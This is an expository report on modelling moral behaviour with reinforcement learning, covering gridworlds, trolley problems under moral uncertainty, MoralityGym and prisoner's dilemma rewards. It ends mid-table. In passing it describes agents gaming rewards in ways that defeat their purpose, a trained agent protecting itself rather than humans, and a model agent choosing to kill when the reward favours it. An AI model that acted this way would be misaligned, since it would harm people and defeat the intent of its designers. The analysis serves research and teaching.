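# Modelling ethical behaviour with deep reinforcement learning: what learned agents can and cannot show about moral norms

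## What these experiments consist of, and four things they might show

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial, error and reward. It is called deep reinforcement learning when a neural network stores what the software has learned. Since 2016 researchers have used reinforcement learning to study ethical behaviour. They place an artificial agent in a small simulated world where some actions are morally better than others, let it learn, and record what it then does. The worlds include trolley problems, where the agent can save several people by sacrificing one; prisoner's dilemmas, where two players each gain by betraying the other; text adventures; the arcade game Pac-Man; and communities of foragers with food taboos.

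The work belongs to machine ethics, which Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, describe as the study of how autonomous systems can achieve ethical behaviour. Researchers pursue it partly because people want machines that act acceptably and partly for scientific reasons. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, suggest that such agents could add to the understanding of human morality and let philosophers test ethical frameworks in simulation. For both purposes, it is difficult to turn a moral requirement into a number or a constraint without losing its meaning, and to decide what the resulting behaviour is evidence of.

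### A flower bed on a six-square grid

For example, a delivery robot might start in the top left square of a grid with two rows and three columns, and have to reach a door in the top right square. Somebody's flower bed is in the top middle square, and the bottom row is pavement. The robot can reach the door in two moves by crossing the flower bed, or in four by going around it on the pavement.

Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, set out the standard vocabulary for describing such a world. The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the square the robot occupies. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. On this grid the outcome of each action is certain, but it would be uncertain if the robot slipped one time in ten on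 wet pavement. The *reward function* assigns a number to each outcome, here 10 for reaching the door and 0 for anything else. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot can choose among four actions in each of the five squares where it still has a choice, so there are 1,024 policies that always choose the same action in the same square.

The formalism usually assumes that the present state contains everything needed to predict the next one. This can be a problem in ethics. If the robot had promised the gardener to keep off, for example, the promise would not affect its choices unless the designer had included it in the state.

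Training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σₜ γᵗrₜ ]

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward from move t (counting from zero), and E is the average over whatever is left to chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the undiscounted sum, where γ equals 1.

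With γ at 0.9, crossing the flowers brings the reward of 10 on the second move, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Taking the pavement brings the same reward on the fourth move, for a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so a robot that learns well will trample the flowers every time.

The designer can discourage the short route by adding an *intrinsic reward*, a term beyond the game's own reward. If the penalty for entering the flower bed is 1, the short route is still better, at 8 against 7.29. If the penalty is 2, the short route falls to 7 and the robot goes round. The tipping point is 1.71. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the robot more patient and lowers the tipping point to about 0.2, so a penalty of 1 is now more than enough. The designer meant "keep off the flowers", but the reward function is closer to "keep off the flowers unless the detour loses too much reward", and how much is too much depends partly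 on γ, which has nothing to do with flowers. This is a small example of the *specification problem*, the difficulty of stating a goal so that maximising it produces what one meant.

How does the robot find the better route? In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for every state s and action a: its estimate of the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move it corrects one entry:

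Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close. Suppose α is 0.5, every entry starts at zero and there is no penalty. The first time the robot steps from the flowers to the door, the entry for that move rises from 0 to 5. The next time it steps from the start into the flowers, the entry for that move rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, although the move itself earned no reward. Value thus spreads backwards from the door. The robot mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but now and then it tries one at random, since otherwise it might never discover the pavement. A robot learning to avoid the flowers will therefore usually step on them during training.

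### What the network adds, and what other learners change

The flower-bed table needs only twenty entries, but a table for every possible Pac-Man screen, or every paragraph of a text adventure, would be too large to be practical. It would also treat two nearly identical screens as unrelated. Deep Q-learning, as Tennant and colleagues explain, uses a network that takes a description of the state and estimates the value of each action. Other methods train a network to give the probability of each action directly, and many train one network to choose actions and another to evaluate them. In all of these methods, the agent can act in states it has never met by using what the network learned from similar ones. However, the network may not have learned which similarities matter morally. If it has only seen red flowers, it may have learned to avoid anything red instead of learning to avoid flowers.

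When several agents learn at once, an agent's expected return can change because the others are updating their policies, even if its own policy stays the same. Suppose a gardener, also a learning agent, learns that locking the gate to the flower bed increases its own return. The robot that heads for the flowers now wastes a move at the gate before going round, and its return drops from 9 to about 6.56. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats this dependence on other agents' learning as the basic difference from learning alone, and explains that the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold.

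Agents that each learn well can still produce a bad result for the group. In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does so. Tennant and colleagues note that agents trained only on their own game rewards often learn to defect in such games, while human players find ways to cooperate. This contrast is one reason people who study norms are interested in social dilemmas.

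### Norms, morals and pyjamas

Norms are a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), social sanctions and pressure typically keep them in place. For interpreting experiments, this report defines a norm as a shared classification of behaviour as permitted or not, which a group upholds by responding to violations. A *sanction* is a penalty or public mark that others impose on an agent for breaking a norm.

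The responses matter because a regularity alone does not establish a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does whether or not others do it. It also describes a norm that hardly shows in behaviour. Among the Ik, whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied, starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect them to share the catch. They shared little, but the norm of sharing explained why they hunted alone. So a simulation in which every robot ends up on the pavement has produced a regularity, but this is a norm only if the other robots react when one cuts across.

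*The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews the psychologist Elliot Turiel's work from the 1970s onwards. Turiel asked young children about one child hitting another and about a child wearing pyjamas to school. He then asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, or if it happened at another school. Children typically said that hitting would still be wrong and pointed to the harm, but that wearing pyjamas was wrong only where there was a rule against it. The rule against hitting is a *moral norm*, meaning that people take it to bind for reasons other than local custom, while the rule about pyjamas is a *convention*.

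The distinction between moral and conventional violations is less clear than the examples suggest. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, among others, objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral. The test can also fail to separate the two kinds of violation. In *No Fair!*, about 70 per cent of four-year-olds said a moral violation would still not be okay if the teacher permitted it, and about 64 per cent said the same of a conventional one, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. This weakens the teacher question as a test at that age, but leaves open whether the children would tell the two apart by other means.

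Calling a norm moral distinguishes it from conventional, legal or aesthetic norms but does not endorse it, since a moral norm in this sense may be mistaken. A reward function has no natural way to represent this distinction. It can assign the same penalty of 2 to hitting someone, to wearing pyjamas, or to breaking a "silly rule", a norm that benefits nobody directly but that a group enforces like any other.

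### Doing the right thing, and doing it for the right reason

Suppose two robots both take the pavement, the first because its designer put a penalty on the flowers. The second has no such penalty, but somebody left coins on the pavement that are worth the detour. An observer who sees only their routes cannot tell the robots apart. Without the coins, the second robot would go straight through the flower bed.

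The usual terms for discussing what these experiments might show come from recent work on language models. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, credit Julia Haas and colleagues with distinguishing *moral performance*, the production of morally acceptable outputs, from *moral competence*, the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. Performance without competence leads to what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, in which a system imitates the outward form of moral reasoning but has no stable commitments.

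Researchers can test for competence by changing the situation. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of Haas, gave an example to the UAB Reporter (2026): lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, less so when the lie protects a surprise party, and no more or less so on a Tuesday. A competent agent's choices should depend on the party but not on the weekday. Libert and colleagues built a similar test for nine frontier language models and found that rewording a dilemma while keeping every morally relevant fact could change the rate at which a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points. Their test is less demanding than May's definition because it checks only whether a model's choices are consistent, not the reasons for them. If a model fails, its good performance on one wording is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. The same doubt arises in simpler form with a small game-playing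 agent, whose designer has the advantage of knowing exactly what it was rewarded for.

### From hand-written rules to learning

The field of machine ethics took shape around a 2006 workshop. Much of its early work was *top-down*, meaning that researchers wrote an ethical theory or a code of conduct into the machine, often as rules in formal logic. A regulator can easily inspect such rules to see what the machine may not do. But somebody has to define "harm" for every situation the machine might meet, and two good rules may conflict. Tennant and colleagues recall an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stops moving because its laws conflict, leaving its human colleagues in danger. Experimenters have since reported similar deadlocks in real robots. In the *bottom-up* approach, the machine learns ethical behaviour from experience, human demonstrations or human feedback. This approach copes better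 with unforeseen situations, but it needs a lot of experience and offers few guarantees. The machine may also find ways to collect the reward that defeat the reward's purpose. Many experiments with moral rewards combine the two approaches, with a person writing the principle into the reward and the agent learning how to act on it.

Vishwanath and colleagues searched for papers published before January 2024 that combined reinforcement learning with machine ethics. The number of such papers had risen since 2020 and peaked in 2023. Researchers most often intervened on the reward function, in 22 of the papers the review lists, compared with eight for the policy. Most papers named no moral theory, but the reviewers still classified them by theory. They counted a paper as consequentialist (judging acts by their results) if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms, which partly explains why the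 consequentialist group is so large. They also had trouble identifying the ethical question in some of the test environments, such as one where a robot chef learns which meals its owner likes. The only widely used family of examples involved sharing resources fairly among several agents.

### Four claims

Suppose an experiment succeeds, and the robots keep to the pavement after training. At least four different conclusions might seem to follow, and the question for each later experiment is which of them its result supports.

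The most modest claim is that acceptable behaviour can be engineered, for example that a particular reward or constraint will make a robot keep off the flowers. This is a claim about moral performance. To support it, an experimenter would compare the robot with one trained without the ethical term, then test it on grids it has not seen. Showing that one method is better than another also requires comparing the two directly, but Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers mostly compared their agents with baselines that had no ethical component.

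The experiment might also bear on history, by showing that a norm could have arisen in a certain way. If robots start with no custom of keeping off flower beds, and gardeners who learn to lock gates are enough to produce one, then such a custom can arise without anybody planning it. Showing that a norm did arise this way would take evidence that real communities met the conditions built into the simulation. It would also mean separating the norm's origin from its present use, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the goal a norm serves is usually not the reason it emerged.

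A stronger claim, about psychology, is that humans learn morality in a similar way. Some people defend this idea without relying on simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proposal by Matteo Colombo that people represent norms implicitly, through reinforcement-learning systems in the brain that store maps of what different environments reward. Rival views include that people store norms as something like sentences, and that some norms exist only in patterns of interaction and not in anyone's head. Testing the psychological claim would require evidence from people as well as agents, such as whether children learn rules in the same order as the agents or make the same mistakes.

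Finally, someone might conclude that the norm is justified, that people really ought to keep off the flowers. This is a claim about what anyone has good reason to do, whereas the claims about engineering, origins and learning concern what machines, communities and children do. Tennant and colleagues' hope of testing ethical frameworks in simulation comes closest to this claim, though "testing" a framework could also mean something more limited, such as working out what happens when a whole population follows it.

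## Cake or Death and the trolley gridworlds: acting when unsure what is right

A designer who writes a penalty for flower beds already knows that the robot should keep off them. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, considered an agent that has to find out what is right while acting. Their agent starts with several candidate reward functions and does not know which of them is the "true" ethical utility function.

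Abel and colleagues describe this with a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Like the robot's grid, it has states, actions and rewards, but the agent cannot see the whole state. Instead, it gets observations that depend on the state and uses them to work out how probable each possible state is. Abel and colleagues put the ethical truth in the hidden part of the state, so what is right becomes one more fact for the agent to discover.

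### Cake or Death in numbers

Their first example comes from Stuart Armstrong, who studied a similar agent in 2015. The agent can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which of the two is ethical. It begins with even odds. Baking earns 1 if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. The wrong act earns 0, and asking costs nothing. The companion always answers truthfully. There are three policies to compare:

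- Bake at once: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- Kill at once: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
- Ask, then do what the companion says is right: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Asking first is best, which Abel and colleagues call sensible. They calculated these values from the known rewards and probabilities, without training an agent. The example therefore shows what an ideal agent would do in this model, but not whether an agent would learn to do the same.

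The value of killing at once is more worrying. Without a companion to ask, the agent would kill three people, because the reward for killing is three times the reward for baking and wrongful killing carries no penalty. It would do so whenever it put the chance that killing is right above one in four. Even with a companion, killing at once would be best if asking reduced the reward by more than 0.5, or if the discount factor γ were below 0.75. An unreliable companion may not prevent the killing either. Suppose the companion is wrong 30 per cent of the time and says that baking is right. Baking is then worth 0.7 and killing 0.9, so the agent kills despite the companion's answer. A penalty of 30 for wrongful killing would prevent all of this, but the designer would have to know to include it.

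Armstrong's agent had a different problem, which the POMDP solves. That agent maximised a mixture of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their current probabilities, and the mixture changed as it learned. Under an even mixture, baking is worth 0.5 and killing 1.5. If the agent asks, it will bake half the time and kill half the time, which is worth only 1 under the same mixture, so it does better to kill at once without asking. In the POMDP, the agent's objective stays fixed and only its beliefs change, so it cannot make its task easier by staying ignorant.

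In the second example, Burning Room, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route goes through the fire, which destroys the robot 70 per cent of the time. The long route avoids the fire, but 5 per cent of the time the object burns before the robot gets there. The robot does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or about the robot, and asking carries a penalty of 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire.

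Their own figures support this only for some beliefs about the owner's preference. During a fire, they value the long route at 5.7 whatever the owner prefers. They value the short route at 6.5 if the owner prefers the object and at −11 if the owner prefers the robot. A robot that would otherwise take the long route therefore gains from asking only if the owner prefers the object, and the gain is 0.8. Asking carries a penalty of 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of that answer is above 0.625. At even odds, the robot should take the long route without asking.

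Abel and colleagues argue that their agent would not carry out horrible medical experiments on people to learn whether such experiments are wrong, because the penalty for the experiments would outweigh the value of the knowledge. But this safeguard works only if the reward function already penalises the experiments heavily. If the agent is unsure whether they are wrong, it will expect a smaller penalty, in proportion to its doubt. Abel and colleagues also leave open who should teach the agent and what it should do when its teachers disagree.

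### Does the model make killing right?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that the model makes killing morally right wherever the moral reward function rewards it. In the state where killing earns 3, every morally best policy includes killing three people. They compare this to an agent that is unsure whether it is rational to eat nutritious food or to commit suicide, so it asks, and kills itself if the answer is suicide. They also argue that the "sensible" policy is moral only incidentally. Abel and colleagues recommend it because it maximises expected reward, but if baking is in fact right, an agent that bakes without asking acts just as morally. Knoks and Slavkovik do credit the model with a separate moral reward function, which gives "morally right" something definite to refer to.

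A defender could reply that the agent only considers the possibility that killing is right, which does not make it true. Knoks and Slavkovik allow that Abel and colleagues may have meant this, or may have meant the example as a joke. But the designer still has to choose which moral views the agent considers and how probable each one is. Giving "killing is right" a probability of one half is the most important moral judgement in the example, and it is a bad one. A sensible person who was told to kill three people would also start to doubt the companion, but the agent cannot, because the model assumes that the companion is always right.

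### Two theories without an exchange rate

The companion in Cake or Death knows the answer, but no one can provide the answer to the long-running disagreement between moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) addresses this disagreement using two theories. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, so here it counts the people harmed. Deontology judges acts by rules, and the paper's version counts only harm that the agent causes, not harm that it fails to prevent.

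Each theory i gives every action a score, its *choice-worthiness* Wᵢ. The agent, or its designer, also has a *credence* Cᵢ in each theory, which is the probability that the theory is correct. The obvious way to combine them is to maximise *expected choice-worthiness* by using the weighted sum as the reward:

R(s,a,s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ Wᵢ(s,a,s′)

Ordinary reinforcement learning can then do the rest. This is a case of *scalarisation*, which means combining several objectives into one number.

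But the sum makes sense only if the theories measure in the same units. Suppose an agent can push one person in front of a trolley to save five. Let p be its credence in utilitarianism, which scores pushing at −1 and doing nothing at −5. The rival theory scores pushing at −k and doing nothing at 0. The expected score is −p − (1 − p)k for pushing and −5p for doing nothing. Pushing therefore wins only if

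4p > (1 − p)k

If k is 1, any credence in utilitarianism above 0.2 justifies pushing. If k is 10, the credence has to be above 0.71, and if k is 100, above 0.96. Neither theory determines k. Under the rival theory, pushing is worse than doing nothing, and every positive k expresses this equally well. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten does not change its preferences, just as changing from metres to centimetres does not change which of two people is taller.

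Ecoffet and Lehman showed that the scale of a theory's scores can affect an agent's choices. Their agent could redirect a trolley towards one person, and its choices changed considerably depending on whether deontology's penalty for doing so was 1 or 10. They suggest that researchers might find a common scale by asking people for scores, or by inferring one from people's choices in different dilemmas. Either method would show how people trade the theories off, but people might do so inconsistently or wrongly.

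### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman instead give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the size of its scores. They tested two ways of doing this on four trolley problems, each set on a small grid. The trolley moves one square per step towards X people, and the agent has to act before it reaches them. During training, X varied between 1 and 10. The table gives the scores for three of the problems.

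| Problem | Outcome | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Redirect the trolley into one person | −1 | −1 |
| Classic | Let it hit X people | −X | 0 |
| Double | Push a large man in front of it | −1 | −4 |
| Double | Redirect it into two people | −2 | −1 |
| Double | Let it hit X people | −X | 0 |
| Doomsday | Redirect it into one person | −1 | −1 |
| Doomsday | Let it hit X people | −X | 0 |
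| Doomsday | Set off a disaster | −300 | −10 |

In the fourth problem, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push the man. The lie is morally neutral under utilitarianism and bad under deontology, though much less bad than pushing.

The first method is *Nash voting*. Each theory has its own neural network, and every network starts an episode with the same budget of votes. At each step, a network casts a positive or negative vote of any size on each available action. The program multiplies each vote by the theory's credence, adds up the results for each action and carries out the action with the highest total. It then deducts the votes each network used from that network's budget. Each network learns to vote in the way that brings the best results by its theory's standard. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which no network can do better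 by changing only its own voting.

Each theory gets the same voting budget, and credence affects only the weight of its votes. Ecoffet and Lehman show why with an example in which casting n votes uses n² of the budget. If budgets were instead divided by credence, with 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology, utilitarianism could cast √0.6, or about 0.77, votes and would beat deontology's 0.63. But if deontology were split into two versions that agree about trolleys, each with a credence of 0.2, together they could cast about 0.89 votes and win, even though the total credence in deontology would still be 0.4.

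In the classic trolley problem, the stakes did not affect the outcome of Nash voting. Each network had only one decision to influence, so it used its whole voting budget on its preferred action, and the theory with the higher credence won. With a credence of 0.51 in deontology, the agent would let the trolley hit ten people as readily as two. When Ecoffet and Lehman put two trolley problems in each episode, the networks learned to save some votes for the second, and the stakes began to affect the agent's decisions.

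Nash voting also failed to compromise. In the double problem with five people on the track and even credences, redirecting the trolley into two people seems a reasonable compromise, since its expected choice-worthiness on the table's scores is −1.5, against −2.5 for either of the other options. But apart from minor artefacts, the agents never chose it, because the option ranked highest by the theory with the higher credence could always win. The agents sometimes compromised when the networks had been trained without information about which theory they would face, because the networks could not then tailor their votes as precisely to an opponent.

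These results are rough because Ecoffet and Lehman trained each version only once and Nash voting often failed to stabilize. In those cases, they published the map of the agent's choices that they judged closest to the equilibrium. With two double trolley problems in a row, they could not tell whether a stable equilibrium existed.

### Voting honestly

The second method, *variance voting*, prevents tactical voting by calculating each theory's votes directly from its preferences. The agent first learns Qᵢ(s,a), the total choice-worthiness that theory i can expect after action a in state s. It subtracts μᵢ(s), the theory's average over the available actions. It then divides by σᵢ, which measures how far the theory's values typically spread around that average in the states the agent encounters. Finally, it weights the results by credence and takes the action with the highest total:

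π(s) = argmaxₐ Σᵢ Cᵢ [Qᵢ(s,a) − μᵢ(s)] / σᵢ

Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so the votes stay the same. As expected, the agent made the same choices in the classic problem whether deontology's penalty was 1 or 10. It redirected the trolley more readily as X rose, and in the double problem it chose the compromise when the credences were close.

A simplified version of the classic problem, with a single choice in each episode, suggests that variance voting takes the missing exchange rate from the range of cases the agent faces. If X varies evenly from 1 to 10, σ is about 2.6 for utilitarianism and half the penalty for deontology. Redirecting then wins if p(X − 1) is greater than about 5.2(1 − p), which is the earlier rule with k set to 5.2. To save five people, the agent needs a credence in utilitarianism above 0.57. If X varied from 1 to 100, k would be about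 57, and the agent would need a credence above 0.93 to save the same five people. Whether it saves them therefore depends on how many people other trolleys threaten, which is hard to defend as a moral consideration.

The doomsday problem shows the same weakness. Neither theory ever favours setting off the disaster, so adding that option should make no difference. Ecoffet and Lehman found that, with the option added, the agent let the trolley run on in many cases where it had previously redirected the trolley. The disaster increases the spread of the utilitarian scores more than the spread of the deontological scores, which weakens the utilitarian vote on everything else. In the simplified version, adding the disaster raises k from 5.2 to about 31, and the credence needed to save five people from 0.57 to 0.89. Nash voting did not have this problem.

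A designer could delete options that every theory rejects, but this would fail if even one theory with a tiny credence favoured the disaster. A more general obstacle is the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule without an element of chance can meet three conditions at once: it never chooses an option when every voter prefers another, adding an option never makes a different losing option win, and no single voter always decides. Variance voting meets the first condition but breaks the second. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does the reverse, but they have not proved it.

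Choosing a theory at random, weighted by credence, would avoid Arrow's result, but it would be dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent favoured the disaster, and the agent chose again at every step, the chance of disaster within a thousand steps would be 63 per cent.

Much of this could have been worked out on paper. Training agents was most useful in the guard problem, because philosophers usually discuss moral uncertainty as a choice between whole outcomes, while a reinforcement-learning agent chooses one small step at a time. When ordinary Q-learning was used to learn each theory's values, the agent often lied to the guard and then did not push the man, which is worse than some other option under both theories. This happened because Q-learning values an action as if the best available action will follow. The utilitarian value of lying was therefore based on a push coming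 next, but deontology won the vote at that step.

Ecoffet and Lehman call this the *illusion of control*. They removed it by using the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the value of the best one. The agent then lied without pushing only in rare cases, which they attribute to unstable training. The corrected method is still not guaranteed to settle. They constructed a case in which choosing either of two actions changes the spreads so that the other action wins the next vote, and the agent alternates between them forever.

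### Credences that depend on the situation

Ecoffet and Lehman keep the credences fixed within each episode. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital can save either an unconscious patient in one room or a store of insulin in another. The country is under blockade, and without the insulin many diabetics may die. The robot predicts that the blockade will last, so utilitarianism favours saving the insulin. But the robot has little time or computing power, and a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade will probably end soon. Szabo and Modgil would therefore give utilitarianism less weight when judging the insulin room, where its verdict depends on an unreliable forecast, than when judging the patient's room.

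If credences differ between actions, the robot can choose an action that both theories rank lower. Suppose the insulin scores 10 and the patient 9 under utilitarianism, while they score 2 and 1 under deontology. If utilitarianism has a credence of 0.1 for the insulin and 0.5 for the patient, and deontology has the remainder, the insulin's total is 2.8 and the patient's is 5, so the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods, including expected choice-worthiness, can produce this result. They do not think it is necessarily a fault, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses in the combined data.

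But the reversal also depends on the scale. If utilitarianism's scores for the two rooms were 1 and 0, its preference between them would be the same, but the robot would save the insulin by 1.9 to 0.5. Only the size of a theory's units matters when each theory has a single credence, but the choice of zero matters too when each action has a separate credence, so the designer then has to set two arbitrary numbers for each theory.

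In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) represent the situation differently for each moral theory, so they can use numbers for utilitarianism and duties for deontology. Their planner uses the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's method of *hypothetical retrospection*, which judges a choice by how well one could defend it afterwards. They tested the planner on whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

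### MoralityGym and its rankings

A designer can also avoid setting exchange rates between moral requirements by ranking them, so that the higher one always prevails. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in 98 trolley-style environments. In each, an agent must reach a goal square while trolleys threaten humans, animals or robots. It can pull levers and push bystanders, and in some environments it can sacrifice itself. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 100 if it comes to harm. The program records moral violations separately, so an agent can score well on the task and still behave badly.

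For each norm, the designer specifies a pattern of behaviour, a measure of how far the agent shows it, whether it is required or forbidden, and the norm's rank. The agent gets a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and its overall score is a weighted average. The weights are so unequal that a small improvement on a higher norm counts for more than perfect obedience to all the lower ones. With two norms, the standard weights are 200 and 1.

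In one environment, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes a bystander onto the track. The two norms are to avoid harming anyone personally, which here means pushing, and to minimise deaths. Applying the weights to each action gives these scores:

| Action | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
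|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the ranking turns pushing from the worst action into the best. Under the first ranking, the other two actions also score almost the same, since two extra deaths lower the score by only 0.002. An agent can therefore score close to 1 after letting people die when it could easily have saved them.

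Rosen and colleagues trained four kinds of agent using PPO, a standard method that improves a policy in small steps, or a related method. Plain PPO learned only from the task reward. Shaped PPO learned from the task reward minus a weighted moral cost. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), tried to maximise the task reward while keeping the moral cost within a limit of zero. Rosen and colleagues averaged the scores over several versions of each environment and reported results for 14 combinations of environment and ranking.

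| Agent | Lowest score | Highest score | Combinations where it scored below random behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped PPO | 0.786 | 0.996 | 0 of 14 |
| CPO | 0.470 | 0.906 | 2 of 14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.019 | 0.764 | 13 of 14 |
| Plain PPO | 0.019 | 0.520 | 12 of 14 |

Shaped PPO did best in every combination. It had trained on a penalty calculated from the same ranking that produced its score, so its success shows that an agent can learn a ranking when its reward includes one. This is useful evidence of moral performance by the designer's standard, but it does not test whether the agent would follow the ranking in an environment unlike those it trained on. Plain PPO had no information about the norms, so its low scores are weak evidence about the method. In environments that allowed self-sacrifice, it tended to protect itself rather than humans, as expected of an agent that loses 100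 for being harmed.

The poor results of PPO-Lagrangian are more informative, because that agent did have the moral cost to learn from. They show that stating a requirement as a constraint does not guarantee that a learning agent will meet it. The comparison with shaped PPO is less clear, since Rosen and colleagues ran the two constrained methods with different software and settings. Random behaviour is also a stronger baseline than it sounds. It scored 0.955 in one self-sacrifice environment, probably because an agent moving at random rarely pushes anyone.

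Rosen and colleagues wrote all four rankings themselves. The simplest puts minimising harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. Another puts avoiding personal harm to a human above minimising the number of humans harmed. The remaining two add a norm against harm to the agent itself. Rosen and colleagues defend the rankings with arguments from moral philosophy and evidence from psychology, such as studies in which people judge harm to humans as more serious than harm to animals.

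The psychological evidence is about what people believe, and people could be wrong. It also does not support rankings this strict. Someone reluctant to push one person to save five may still be willing to do it to save a million, but an agent that follows the ranking would refuse in both cases. The philosophical argument for putting humans before animals is that human welfare is more complex. This might be a reason to give a human more weight than an animal, but not to give one human priority over any number of animals. A utilitarian would normally take the numbers into account.

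Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking cannot represent a tragic dilemma, in which two conflicting norms have equal force. Their framework requires every norm to have a different rank, so the designer must decide all such cases before the agent starts to learn.

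## Moral theories as rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

The agents in the trolley problems never interact with agents that have different moral views. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) gave agents one moral theory each, written as an intrinsic reward, and paired them with partners that had the same theory, a different one or none.

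The main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The same three researchers used these payoffs in their later work, with the agent's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns the agent 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. But if both players defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. The players meet many times, so each can respond to what the other did before.

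### Five rewards on one payoff table

A selfish agent learns from its own payoff. For the moral agents, an intrinsic reward replaces the payoff altogether. With M for the agent's own payoff and O for its partner's, the five rewards are:

- Utilitarian: M + O
- Deontological: −ξ if the agent defects after its partner cooperated on the previous move, and 0 otherwise
- Equality: 1 − |M − O| / (M + O)
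- Kindness: ξ if the agent cooperates, and 0 otherwise
- Mixed: β × equality + (1 − β) × kindness, with the kindness reward scaled down to 1

Tennant and colleagues set ξ to 5 and β to 0.5. Applied to the payoffs above, the formulas give these rewards:

| Agent, partner | Utilitarian | Deontological, if the partner cooperated last time | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
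| Cooperates, defects | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects, defects | 2 | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Under the utilitarian reward, an agent receives 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting if its partner cooperates, and 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting if its partner defects. Cooperation is therefore *dominant*, meaning that it is the better move whatever the partner does, so the agent no longer faces a dilemma. Cooperation is better because it lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 but raises the partner's by 3.

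Mutual defection earns the full equality reward of 1, the same as mutual cooperation, although both players earn only a third as much. An equality agent does best by matching its partner's move, whether that is cooperation or defection. The mixed reward favours cooperating with a cooperator, but against a defector both moves score 0.5. On these payoffs, any extra weight on equality would make the agent defect against a defector.

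The 2023 experiment used slightly milder payoffs. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 1 instead of 0, and mutual defection gives each player 2 instead of 1. Cooperation is still dominant for the utilitarian, and mutual defection still satisfies the equality reward. But the tie in the mixed reward disappears, because cooperating with a defector now earns 0.7, while defecting against one earns 0.5.

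### Cooperators and their exploiters

The 2023 agents did not use neural networks. Each kept a Q-learning table like the delivery robot's, with one state for each combination of the two players' previous moves. A pair played 10,000 rounds, starting with random moves and gradually ceasing to experiment. Tennant and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each pairing. By the end, the agents behaved as follows:

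| Pairing | Result in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
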